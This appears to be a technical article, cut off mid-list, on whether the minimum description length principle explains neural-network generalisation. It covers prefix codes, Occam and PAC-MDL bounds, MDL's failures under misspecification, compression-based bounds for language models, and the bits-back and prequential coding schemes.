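# Minimum description length as an explanation of why learning algorithms generalise, and the cost of describing the learner

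## Codes, Occam's razor and the puzzle of generalisation

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing between explanations of data. It favours the explanation that lets one write down both the explanation and the data in the fewest bits. Statisticians have used the rule to choose models since the late 1970s. Machine-learning researchers have also used it to explain why learning algorithms, especially neural networks, make good predictions about data they were not trained on. How well it explains this depends partly on the number of bits needed to describe the learning algorithm, which most accounts leave out.

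### Training data, test data and a puzzle

A learning algorithm takes in examples and returns a predictor. In image classification, an example is a picture with a label such as "frog" or "truck", and the predictor assigns labels to pictures. A neural network is a predictor whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually means gradient descent, in which a computer measures the error on some examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. A learner consists of the architecture (the layout of the network), the initial weights or the rule for drawing them, the optimiser that adjusts the weights, the optimiser's settings, and the rule for stopping.

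Researchers train a model on part of their labelled data and keep the rest as test data. The generalisation gap is how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data, and researchers estimate it using the test data. A model that mislabels 2% of its training pictures and 12% of its test pictures has an estimated gap of ten percentage points.

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical treatment, relates the gap between training error and true error to the capacity of the model class, which is roughly how freely its predictors can fit arbitrary labels. When capacity is small compared with the number of examples, training error is probably close to true error for every predictor in the class at once, including the one the learner returns. The theory gives no such guarantee for a class that can fit any labels.

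Neural networks can fit more or less anything. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of Inception, an image network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. The network had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every picture. It labelled all the training pictures and 85.75% of the test pictures correctly. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained again with the same network, optimiser and settings. Training accuracy again reached 100%, but test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes.

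The effect also appeared in other networks and with pictures of pure noise, where the networks still fitted the training labels perfectly. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share of random ones, so the networks were picking up the remaining signal while fitting the noise. On ImageNet, with over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels. With real labels and no added regularisation, it scored 99.53% in training and 59.80% on the test. That gap is large, so the network generalised well only by comparison with the 0.1% that guessing would score. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with the pictures trimmed as in the experiment, this comes to about 102,000 weights.

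Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the random labels rule out the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture could express. Random labels force a high error on new data. If the reachable predictors formed a simple class, training error would have to stay close to that high error, but it fell to zero. Regularisers, the usual ways of constraining a model, do not account for the good test scores either. The 85.75% came with all of them switched off, and switching them on added about three and a half points.

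Suppose the data are noisy, so that even the best possible predictor errs on a fraction q of new cases. A model that fits its training data perfectly then has a gap of at least q between its training error and its error on new cases, however many examples it was trained on. No theorem can therefore guarantee that the gap for such a model shrinks to zero.

These results do not contradict the classical theorems, because a learner without a guarantee can still generalise. The theorems just do not apply here, and Sterkenburg and colleagues still describe the debate over what should replace them as "far from settled". But the experiment does narrow the search for a replacement. Only the labels changed between the run that generalised and the run that did not, so any quantity that depends on the architecture or the learner alone is the same in both runs and cannot explain the difference. Description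 length also depends on the labels, so it can differ between the runs.

### Why a probability is a codelength

Suppose a sender encodes the symbols a, b, c and d as 0, 10, 110 and 111. The receiver can read 0110100 as a, c, b, a without separators between the codewords, because no codeword is the beginning of another. A code with this property is called a prefix code.

Short codewords are in limited supply. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, the lengths in any prefix code satisfy the Kraft inequality:

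Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

The inequality holds because a codeword of length L begins a fraction 2^(−L) of all infinite sequences of coin tosses. No sequence can begin with two different codewords, so these fractions do not overlap and their sum cannot exceed one. In the example they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to exactly one. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix code with those lengths.

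Numbers that are never negative and add up to at most one can be treated as probabilities. A codeword of L bits therefore corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), and an outcome with probability p corresponds to a codeword of −log₂ p bits. Everything later depends on this correspondence. Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, but rounding adds at most one bit to a long message encoded as a single unit, and the MDL literature ignores it. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that this code is preferred because no other code has a shorter average length if the outcomes occur with probabilities p.

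The same counting shows that most data cannot be compressed at all. At most 2^m different strings can have codewords of m bits or fewer. So among all strings of n bits, at most one in 2^k can be shortened by k bits or more, and the chance of saving even 20 bits on the results of fair coin tosses is at most about one in a million. This holds for any code fixed before anyone sees the data. Someone who chooses the code afterwards can easily cheat by assigning the single digit "1" to whatever sequence turned up.

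A network that classifies pictures normally outputs a probability for each possible label. Its log loss on a picture is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. By the correspondence above, this is also the number of bits a sender would need to transmit that label to a receiver who has the picture and the same network. At a probability of 0.9, the correct label takes 0.15 bits. At 0.1 it takes 3.32 bits, the same as under the uniform code, which treats all ten labels as equally likely. A confident mistake that gives the correct label a probability of only 0.001 takes about ten bits. Added up over a dataset, log loss is the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise in training (apart from the base of the logarithm). Ordinary classifier training therefore already shortens a code for the labels, given the network.

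### The two-part code

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Ten thousand digits that repeat 0001 have a very short program, whereas a record of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that lists every toss. K(x) depends on the programming language, but switching between any two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. Another practical drawback is that no algorithm can compute K(x) for every string.

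This way of measuring simplicity is older than its use in statistics. Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two adequate explanations, gives no way to measure simplicity. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, provided one by basing a sequence's prior probability on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, produce it. Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same measure of complexity within a few years. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, turned the idea into a working method for time series, which counts the digits needed to write down the series under each candidate model, including the model's parameters, and keeps the model with the lowest count. According to Grünwald, Rissanen drew on Kolmogorov and did not know of Solomonoff's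 paper. Grünwald's 2007 book, *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, collected three decades of results, and Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, extended the survey to the first attempts to apply the theory to deep learning.

In its oldest form the principle tells us to choose the model H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | H) the number needed to describe the data D with the model's help. This is a two-part code. The textbook case is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to spell out. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, and then all the bits go into its coefficients. The smallest sum usually belongs to something in between.

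Suppose a sender must transmit 1,000 yes-or-no labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. The uniform code uses one bit per label, or 1,000 bits in total. Now suppose a rule that takes 40 bits to write down gets 950 of the labels right. The sender transmits the rule, and the receiver applies it to the inputs to get 1,000 guesses, 50 of them wrong. To correct these, the sender first transmits the number of errors, which can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000 and so takes log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. The sender then specifies which 50 guesses to flip. There are about 2^282 ways to pick 50 items out of 1,000, so this takes about 282 bits.

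| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| The rule | 40 |
| The number of errors | 10 |
| Their positions | 282 |
| Total | 332 |
| Uniform code, for comparison | 1,000 |

Log loss gives nearly the same answer. If a predictor assigns probability 0.95 to each of the rule's guesses, its loss is 0.074 bits for each of the 950 correct guesses and 4.32 bits for each of the 50 wrong ones. The total is 286 bits, not counting the bits needed to send the receiver the figure 0.95.

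Most of the 332 bits describe the errors, and only a few describe the rule. A much longer rule would still have shortened the message, provided it took fewer than 708 bits. A rule that listed all 1,000 answers would make no errors but save nothing. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the saving of 668 bits. If the labels had been coin tosses, the probability of a message this short, in any code fixed beforehand, would have been at most one in 2^668.

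In the random-label experiment, the uniform code needs about 166,000 bits for the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10. If the labels are random, no code chosen in advance is likely to beat that by more than a few bits. A network that reproduces them without error reduces L(D | H) to almost zero, so L(H) must be at least about 166,000 bits. As Blier and Ollivier (2018) note in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, such networks fit the random labels but do not compress them. With real labels the total can be far smaller, though nothing so far shows that it is. Training accuracy was 100% in both cases, so it could not distinguish them.

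In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied this accounting to neural networks. They imagined a sender who trains a network, transmits its weights and then transmits the remaining errors, and they argued that networks generalise well when the weights contain much less information than the training labels. They did not count the architecture, which sender and receiver had agreed on beforehand, or the numbers that defined the code, which were few enough to ignore. Later work makes similar omissions. In the coding scheme of *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the two parties share the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser and its settings before transmission begins. A receiver who started with nothing would need a program specifying all of these. For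 a learner A, the length of the shortest such program is the learner's length, K(A). Leaving out K(A) is harmless if it is small, or if it is the same on both sides of a comparison.

### Three claims under one name

"MDL explains generalisation" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

The minimum description length explanation can mean that a short total description guarantees good prediction, which would need a proof. The coin-toss arithmetic points towards such a theorem, but it shows only that the labels have some regularity, not that the regularity will carry over to new cases. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that the simplicity of an individual model, as opposed to a class of models, has any provable connection to generalisation. They grant that there are bounds for single models based on compression, but object that these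 are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under a prior chosen beforehand. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the learning problem. This objection is strong against anyone who hopes to show in advance that networks must generalise. It is weaker once someone has measured the description of a particular network, because that network's compressibility is then known.

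It can also mean that trained networks do in fact give short descriptions of their data, which has to be measured. Measured the obvious way, by writing out every weight at the standard 32 bits, the Inception network above takes nearly 53 million bits, more than 300 times what the uniform code needs for the labels. Blier and Ollivier nevertheless got well below the uniform code on the same dataset, with a code that never transmits the weights. Much of the dispute is about whether their total is the right one to count and whether it should include the learner.

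The claim that MDL explains generalisation can also mean that networks predict well because training tends to find short descriptions. That is a causal claim about gradient descent, and neither a theorem nor a measured codelength establishes it. Ordinary cross-entropy covers only L(D | H) and leaves out the description length of the weights, so Hinton and van Camp had to add a term for it. If standard training nonetheless favours networks with short descriptions, the preference must come from somewhere else, such as the architecture, the initial weights or the path that gradient descent takes. Grünwald defends MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data, one that can work well even in a complicated world. But nobody designed gradient descent to follow that strategy, and a network might end up with a short description merely because the labels were easy.

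## When a short description guarantees good predictions

A short description of known labels can guarantee good predictions of new ones only under some assumption that connects the new cases to the old ones. The simplest assumption is that all the cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. A short rule that fits the data then provably predicts well.

### The Occam bound

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) proved in *Occam's razor* that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with the observations is also an efficient learning algorithm, one that very probably reaches low error on new cases. The argument rests mainly on counting the rules that could fit the observations by luck.

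We choose a prefix code for rules before seeing any data, then draw m labelled examples independently from some distribution. A rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same distribution. If the error is above ε, the rule labels any one example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). A single bad rule is therefore unlikely to label every example correctly, but if there are a great many bad rules, some probably will.

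The Kraft inequality limits how many short rules there can be. Give every rule of length L the threshold

ε(L) = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

where δ is the risk of failure one is willing to run. A rule whose error exceeds its threshold fits all the examples with probability below e^(−ε(L)m), which equals δ × 2^(−L). Adding up these probabilities over all such rules gives at most δ, because the terms 2^(−L) sum to at most one. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every rule of L bits that fits all m examples has an error of at most ε(L).

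For a rule of 1,000 bits that fits 60,000 examples, with δ = 0.05, the length contributes 1,000 × ln 2, or 693, and the confidence term contributes 3. Dividing the total of 696 by 60,000 gives an error of at most about 1.2%. Lowering δ to one in a million leaves the bound at about 1.2%, but lengthening the rule to 10,000 bits raises it to 11.6%.

A rule that errs on a fraction ê of its training examples has a similar guarantee, with a larger penalty:

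error ≤ ê + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

For the earlier example of a 40-bit rule with 50 errors in 1,000 labels, this comes to 5% plus 12.4 points, or 17.4%.

Both bounds hold for all rules at once, so a rule gets the same guarantee whether gradient descent or a lucky guess produced it. Langford (2005) proved that nobody can improve the Occam bound without extra information.

The bound also gives a sensible result for the random-label experiment. A network that reproduces the random CIFAR-10 labels takes at least about 166,000 bits to describe, and at that length the formula only limits the error to 230%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it guarantees nothing better than guessing. With the real labels, the same network mislabelled 14.25% of the test pictures. To guarantee that figure from the training data alone, someone would have to describe the network in about 10,300 bits,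 or one bit for every 160 weights.

### What the bound assumes

The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, the formula could guarantee good predictions from a table of the training labels, which is useless on new data. If anyone used the labels to choose the architecture or initial weights that the code presupposes, the bits that specify this choice belong in L. But widening the choice can add few bits. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, point out that making a finite class of rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the description of each rule.

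New cases must also come from the same distribution as the old ones. The same paper shows a failure when they don't, in a comparison of two ways for a language model to solve a problem through subproblems. In one, the model writes every step into a single running text. In the other, it opens a fresh text for each subproblem and returns only the answer. With enough data, the single-text model caught up on problems like those in training. On problems with only modestly longer written solutions, its accuracy collapsed, while the other model stayed accurate. A single running text also shows the model irrelevant clues. For example, an inner subproblem may return a value that happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, and the model can learn to copy it. This shortcut may be shorter than the real rule, and it fits the training data just as well. The Occam bound correctly applies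 to both equally, because both do well on new problems like those in training.

The theorem holds for every distribution, so it does not assume that the world is simple. It holds even when the labels are coin tosses, but no short rule fits such labels, so it does not guarantee good predictions in that case.

The proof relies only on the scarcity of short codewords, not on simplicity in any ordinary sense. One could fix a code that gives the shortest codewords to a thousand extremely long programs, and those programs would get the best guarantees. Cosma Shalizi makes this point in a note, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), and rejects the common idea that such results explain or even prove Occam's razor. Shalizi is right about the proof. It supports a preference for rules that one singled out in advance, and simple rules qualify only because the usual codes give them short codewords.

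### Beating the true distribution

A related result, the no-hypercompression inequality, holds even when the data points are not independent. Suppose the data x come from a distribution P, and someone fixes a code with lengths L(x) before seeing the data. The code matched to P uses −log₂ P(x) bits. The probability that the fixed code is shorter by c bits or more is at most 2^(−c).

The proof uses the ratio 2^(−L(x)) / P(x). Its average under P is the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over the outcomes that can occur, which is at most one by the Kraft inequality. The ratio is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it is at least 2^c with probability at most 2^(−c). It is at least 2^c exactly when L(x) is at least c bits shorter than −log₂ P(x).

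The earlier counting argument about coin tosses is the special case in which P gives all strings equal probability. More generally, the inequality lets us use compression to test hypotheses. If a code fixed in advance beats the code matched to a proposed P by 20 bits, then either P is false or an event with probability below one in a million occurred. The inequality also limits how far noisy labels can be compressed. A description of them that counts all its bits is unlikely to be more than a few bits shorter than the codelength under their true source. The inequality still applies when the learner is chosen after seeing the data, provided the message length includes the bits that name the learner.

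### The bits needed to send the labels

The Occam bound depends on the length of a rule's description. In *PAC-MDL Bounds*, Blum and Langford (2003) instead use the length of any message that lets a receiver label the inputs, and they show that several standard guarantees of learning theory are all related to this length.

The setting has m training examples and n test examples, drawn together and then split at random. The receiver has all m + n inputs and none of the labels. A message, together with these inputs, determines a predicted label for each input, which may be wrong. The code for messages must not depend on the split. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of test errors in every message's predictions is within a bound that grows with the message's length and its number of training errors.

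The argument relies on the random split between training and test sets. Suppose the two sets are of equal size and a message makes b errors in all. The probability that all b errors fall in the test set is at most 2^(−b). Summing over messages as before shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any message of L bits that gets all the training labels right makes at most L + log₂(1/δ) errors on the test set. With δ = 0.05, a message of 1,000 bits that labels 60,000 training examples perfectly makes at most 1,004 errors on 60,000 test examples, or 1.7%.

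This form suits neural networks because the message can be anything from which the receiver can work out the labels. Instead of listing weights, it might specify a training procedure and supply some data to run it on. Yang and colleagues start from this theorem to bound regret, the number of extra bits a prequential code uses compared with the final trained model.

### Data that are not independent

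Solomonoff's predictor, also called the universal mixture, has a guarantee that holds even when later items in a sequence do not resemble earlier ones, as is often the case in real data. The predictor takes a weighted average of the predictions of all programs. A program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of its length, and the weight then rises or falls according to how well the program predicts. The mixture's total expected log loss is at most the complexity of the source that generates the data plus the entropy of that source, which is the loss that even someone who knew the source could not avoid.

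Solomonoff's setting is a single sequence of symbols. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, adapts the bound to the usual situation in machine learning, where inputs arrive with labels and only the labels need predicting. A program μ reads each input and sets the probabilities of its yes-or-no label. If the shortest version of μ takes C(μ) bits, then over any number N of labels

total expected log loss of the mixture ≤ C(μ) + total entropy of the labels

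The proof starts with the probability that the mixture assigned to the whole run of labels, which is the product of its successive predictions. This probability is also a weighted sum of the probabilities that the individual programs assigned, and the weight on μ is at least 2^(−C(μ)). Since no term in the sum is negative, the mixture gives the labels at least 2^(−C(μ)) times the probability that μ gave them. In bits, its loss therefore exceeds that of μ by at most C(μ), wherever the inputs came from.

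The true source may be too complicated to be of any use, or too slow to run. Bushnaq therefore proves a second version for a mixture limited to programs that run within a fixed time and memory. For any program μ* in this mixture,

total expected log loss of the mixture ≤ C(μ*) + total expected log loss of μ*

So the true source can be complex, as long as some short program predicts nearly as well. Suppose the true source takes 50,000 bits to describe, while a 1,000-bit program has a loss only 0.01 bits per label higher. Over 60,000 labels, the short program limits the excess loss to 1,000 + 600 = 1,600 bits, whereas the true source would give a limit of 50,000 bits.

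Bushnaq also derives a version for neural networks. The mixture averages over all settings of the weights within a large box, and a reference network takes the place of μ*. The reference network's description length is minus the logarithm of the fraction of the box whose networks give almost the same probabilities as it does on every possible input. A network therefore has a short description if many weight settings reproduce it. The bound applies to the Bayesian average over the whole box, not to the single network that gradient descent returns.

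These bounds limit the total loss over the whole sequence. With a source of 1,000 bits and no noise, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits over any number of labels. It loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct label a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, though the bound does not determine when. Averaged over 60,000 labels, the loss is at most 0.017 bits per label. If the cases are independent draws, someone who stops at a random point in the sequence can expect to do about that well on the next case.

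Without independence, the losses can all come late. Suppose two programs classify animals and agree on every outdoor picture, but only one of them is right indoors. The wrong one is 10 bits shorter, so after a million outdoor pictures it still has 1,024 times the weight of the right one. If these two dominate the mixture, the learner loses about 10 bits on the first indoor picture. That loss is within the total the theorem allows, and the correction rules out the wrong program. The theorem therefore still limits the total loss when conditions change, but only for a learner that keeps seeing the correct answers and updating, so the limit doesn't apply to a network with frozen weights.

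### When the shortest description predicts badly

All these theorems limit the error of something that has a short description. The MDL principle goes further and selects the model that gives the shortest total description of the model and its errors. That selection can go wrong no matter how much data there is.

Grünwald and Langford proved this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* with an infinite list of classifiers, each of which outputs the value of its own yes-or-no feature of the input. The first classifier errs on, say, 20% of examples and each of the others on 35%. The others are all correct on 30% of the examples. The remaining 70% are hard, and on these their features are determined by coin tosses.

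In a sample of m examples, a given poor classifier gets every hard example right with a probability of about 2^(−0.7m). The first 2^(0.7m) or so poor classifiers therefore probably include one with no training errors, and naming it takes about 0.7m bits. The good classifier takes only a few bits to name, but listing its errors takes 0.72m bits, so MDL selects a poor classifier. More data do not help. The first poor classifier with no training errors then comes later in the list, but naming it still takes about 0.7 bits per example, compared with 0.72 for listing the good classifier's errors.

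In general, write H(μ) for the number of bits per label needed to correct a rule that errs on a fraction μ of cases:

H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ)

Grünwald and Langford can construct learning problems where the best classifier has error rate μ but MDL settles at any chosen error rate between μ and H(μ)/2. The gap can be largest at μ = 1/5, where MDL's error rate can be almost 16.1 percentage points higher than the best classifier's.

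The example depends on all the models being false. The code for the errors suits a classifier that errs equally often on every input, but for every classifier on the list, the other features can be used to predict much about which labels it gets wrong. If one of the models is true, two-part MDL converges on the best rule, though there is no general guarantee of how quickly. Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that they treat only classifiers with plain yes-or-no outputs, and that an extension to models such as neural networks remains unproved. Grünwald and Roos report the same failure in ordinary linear regression, so it is not limited to contrived lists of classifiers. They add that with finitely many models MDL eventually finds the best one, but may choose arbitrarily bad ones even at fairly large sample sizes.

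Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, worked out exactly how bad it can get. If the best rule errs at rate L\*, the worst error at which two-part MDL can settle is

1 − 2^(−H(L\*))

At L\* = 0.2 this is 39.4%, compared with 36.1% for the older construction. The formula is another form of the Occam bound. Without the step that replaced (1 − ε)^m by e^(−εm), a rule of L bits that fits every example has an error of at most about 1 − 2^(−L/m). MDL never selects a rule whose total description is much longer than mH(L\*) bits, because the good rule and its corrections can always be described in about that length. The theorem therefore still holds. The selected rule generalises badly because it is long, at 0.72 bits per example, even though its total description is the shortest available.

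A two-part code gives a bit of the rule the same weight as a bit of corrections, and Zhu and Srebro show that this penalises long rules too little. If each bit of the rule instead counts about √m times as much, where m is the number of examples, the error does converge to that of the best rule. With 60,000 examples the factor is about 245. Grünwald and Langford had already shown that selecting the rule with the lowest Occam bound, which penalises the rule's length in a similar way, also works. Minimising the plain two-part sum therefore does not guarantee good prediction when the models are false, which is the normal case for neural networks.

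Neural networks often go further than the two-part code would and fit every training label, noise included. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, asked what happens to the shortest program that does this. Suppose a short program h\* gives the correct labels, and random noise then flips a fraction L\* of them. The shortest program that fits all the flipped labels ends up with an error of

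2L\*(1 − L\*)

on new noisy labels, almost twice that of h\* when noise is rare.

One way to fit the noise is to run h\* and store a list of the exceptions. New inputs are almost never on the list, so this program predicts as well as h\*, but identifying the listed inputs takes many bits. A shorter program runs h\* and flips its answer whenever a scrambling function, which turns each input into a random-looking yes or no, gives a yes. Someone who tries enough seeds for the function will find one that gives the right flips on all the training inputs, and writing down that seed takes only about mH(L\*) bits. On new inputs the function still flips a fraction L\* of the answers, but these flips are unrelated to the noise, so the shorter program predicts worse than the one with the list.

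| Error of the best rule | Two-part MDL, all models false (worst case) | Shortest program that fits random label noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 27.8% | 18.0% |
| 20% | 39.4% | 32.0% |

If the noise depends on the input, Manoj and Srebro still guarantee an error no higher than the value in the middle column. In both cases, a program that fits all the noise is still better than guessing as long as the best rule is. Researchers call such overfitting "tempered". *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) extends the result to neural networks, both for the smallest network that fits the noisy labels and for a randomly drawn network that fits them. It uses a similar construction, in which some weights copy a network that gives the correct labels, others store the flips, and two further layers combine the outputs.

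### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Testing the model on held-out text gives a more exact estimate of its loss than any of these theorems. Researchers compute the bounds to find out how much of the model's performance its description length can explain. For years the bounds were vacuous because nobody could describe a language model in few enough bits.

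Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds for such models. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so they treated whole documents as the independent examples. The theorem requires a loss with an upper limit, which log loss lacks, so they blended the model's predictions with the uniform distribution over tokens. To make the model compressible, they kept the random initial weights fixed and trained only a restricted change to them, determined by a small set of numbers. They did not count the architecture in the description length. Their bounds were better than guessing for models with over 800 million parameters, and larger models had better bounds.

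These bounds covered only compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text, according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). This sequel counts tokens instead of documents, which supplies far more data points, and its bounds cover models with up to 70 billion parameters. But its guarantee is weaker than one about new documents, because it concerns only what would happen if someone redrew each next token of the training text while keeping everything before it the same.

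Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. They described each model by rounding its weights to a few bits. The main part of their bound is the description's length in bits per training token, multiplied by the loss of random guessing. In their worked example, with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the theorem guarantees a loss of under 4 nats, compared with about 11 for random guessing. But the gap it allows is nearly as large as the training loss and far larger than the gap researchers observe.

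Rounding a model's weights yields a description that grows with the number of parameters, whatever the model has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing how the model was trained. A "student" model generates candidate training texts from a random seed that sender and receiver share. A "teacher" model trained on real data picks one, and the student trains on it. The receiver can regenerate the candidates, so the sender transmits only which one the teacher picked, which takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. Repeating this process lets the receiver rebuild the student without having the teacher.

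The resulting descriptions take about one bit per parameter for models trained at the 20-to-1 ratio. In Finzi and colleagues' example, using one bit per parameter instead of three would lower the guaranteed gap from 1.8 nats to about 0.7. For models with up to billions of parameters, the new bounds are tighter than even those from a hypothetical method that rounds weights to 4 bits with no loss of accuracy. The number of bits per parameter also falls steadily as models grow, and if that trend continues, the guaranteed gap will shrink towards zero.

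The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher that trained on the real text. Qiu and colleagues calculated the length of the message without sending it, because choosing among the candidates would take impossibly long. Their code, like the others, starts from an initial model and a training procedure that both parties already have.

Unlike a parameter count, the length of the same code changes when training data is repeated. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its description grew faster than the loss fell, so the guarantee was best after about one pass through the data.

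## Describing a trained network by its weights or by its learner

All the guarantees above depend on the length of a message, and there are several ways to send one using a neural network. As before, a sender transmits labels to a receiver who already has the pictures. Blier and Ollivier compared ways to do this on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The uniform code takes 166 kbits (thousand bits) for the CIFAR-10 labels and 199 kbits for the MNIST labels. A message that relies on a network compresses the labels only if it is shorter than that, including whatever the receiver needs to obtain the network.

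### Sending the weights

The most direct method is a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the trained weights and then the labels, encoded using the network's predictions. At the standard 32 bits per weight, the weights alone take more than 8.6 million bits for an MNIST network with 98.4% test accuracy, and more than 428 million bits for a CIFAR-10 network with 92.9% test accuracy. The second figure is about 2,600 times the length of the uniform code.

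Much of this precision is unnecessary. To fit accurate networks on phones, engineers delete the weights that matter least, round the others to a few bits and retrain what is left, or they train a small network to imitate a large one. The compressed sizes that Blier and Ollivier collected from this literature were still above 400 kbits for MNIST and 14 Mbits for CIFAR-10. A 14 Mbit file is small for a phone, but it is 80 times longer than the list of CIFAR-10 labels.

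A less practical method gets much further. Sender and receiver use a shared random seed to generate a full set of initial weights θ₀ and a fixed matrix W. The sender then trains only a short list of numbers φ, and sets the weights of the network to

θ₀ + Wφ

Training can therefore move the weights only within a random subspace with as many dimensions as φ has numbers. The receiver can regenerate θ₀ and W, so the sender transmits only φ. In earlier experiments, 290 numbers (9,280 bits at 32 bits each) were enough for 90% accuracy on MNIST. A CIFAR-10 network with about 70% accuracy needed 2,900 numbers, or 92,800 bits.

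These two figures leave out the corrections to the network's mistakes, because the earlier experiments did not report the training loss. If the MNIST network also mislabels 10% of its training pictures, listing the correct labels takes about another 47 kbits, although a sender who used the network's predicted probabilities could use fewer.

Even a clever code for the weights can overstate a network's complexity. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a model with billions of weights, initialised at random and trained on only a few data points. A short program can repeat those steps, but the final weights look random, so dropping or rounding some of them would do little to shorten the code.

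### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

In 1993, Hinton and van Camp worked out a way to send weights using fewer bits. A weight that can vary a lot without spoiling the predictions doesn't need to be sent precisely. Their sender therefore learns a bell curve Q for each weight, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single number. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a bell curve P, which defines the code for the weights.

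For each weight, the sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value w from Q, then encodes w with the code based on P. If values are rounded to steps of width t, encoding w takes −log₂(t × P(w)) bits. The sender then transmits the errors the network makes with these weights.

The receiver corrects the network's outputs and so obtains all the training labels. With the complete training data, the receiver can run the same learning algorithm as the sender and arrive at the same curve Q. From Q and w, the receiver can then work out which random bits the sender used to draw w. There are −log₂(t × Q(w)) of these bits on average. The sender could have used part of some other message in place of random bits, and the receiver would now have that part too. Hinton and van Camp therefore subtract these bits from the total, which is why the method is known as the bits-back argument. What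 remains for each weight is the average, over values drawn from Q, of

log₂(Q(w) / P(w))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. The step width t has cancelled out.

Suppose P has a standard deviation of 1, Q has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1/4, and the steps are 2^(−20) wide, or about a millionth. Encoding the precise value takes 21.4 bits on average, and the receiver gets 20.0 bits back, so the weight takes 1.3 bits. If Q were identical to P, the weight would take no bits, but training would have learned nothing about it from the data.

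Noisier weights thus take fewer bits to describe, but they also make the outputs noisier and the corrections longer, so training has to balance the two. Hinton and van Camp point out that weight decay, a standard regulariser, is an older and simpler version of this idea. It adds the sum of the squared weights to the training error. Apart from a constant, that sum is proportional to the description length of the weights when they are noiseless and the code is based on a fixed bell curve.

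The refund depends on the receiver rerunning the sender's learning algorithm. A receiver who could run the finished network but not train it could not recover Q, so each weight in the example would take 21.4 bits instead of 1.3. The two parties therefore had to share the learner even in a code that transmits weights.

Hinton and van Camp could compute the description length exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Later researchers estimated it for deeper networks by sampling, and the method became known as the variational code.

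### The prequential code

If the receiver has to run the learner anyway, the sender doesn't need to transmit any weights. In a prequential code (short for "predictive sequential"), the sender and receiver both train the same network on the labels sent so far. Blier and Ollivier's procedure for CIFAR-10 works as follows.

1. The sender transmits the first 10 labels with the uniform code, which takes 33 bits.
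2. Both parties train a network on these 10 labelled pictures. They use the same learner, so they get the same weights.
3. The network assigns probabilities to the possible labels of pictures 11 to 20. The sender encodes the correct labels with these probabilities, and the receiver, who has the same probabilities, decodes them.
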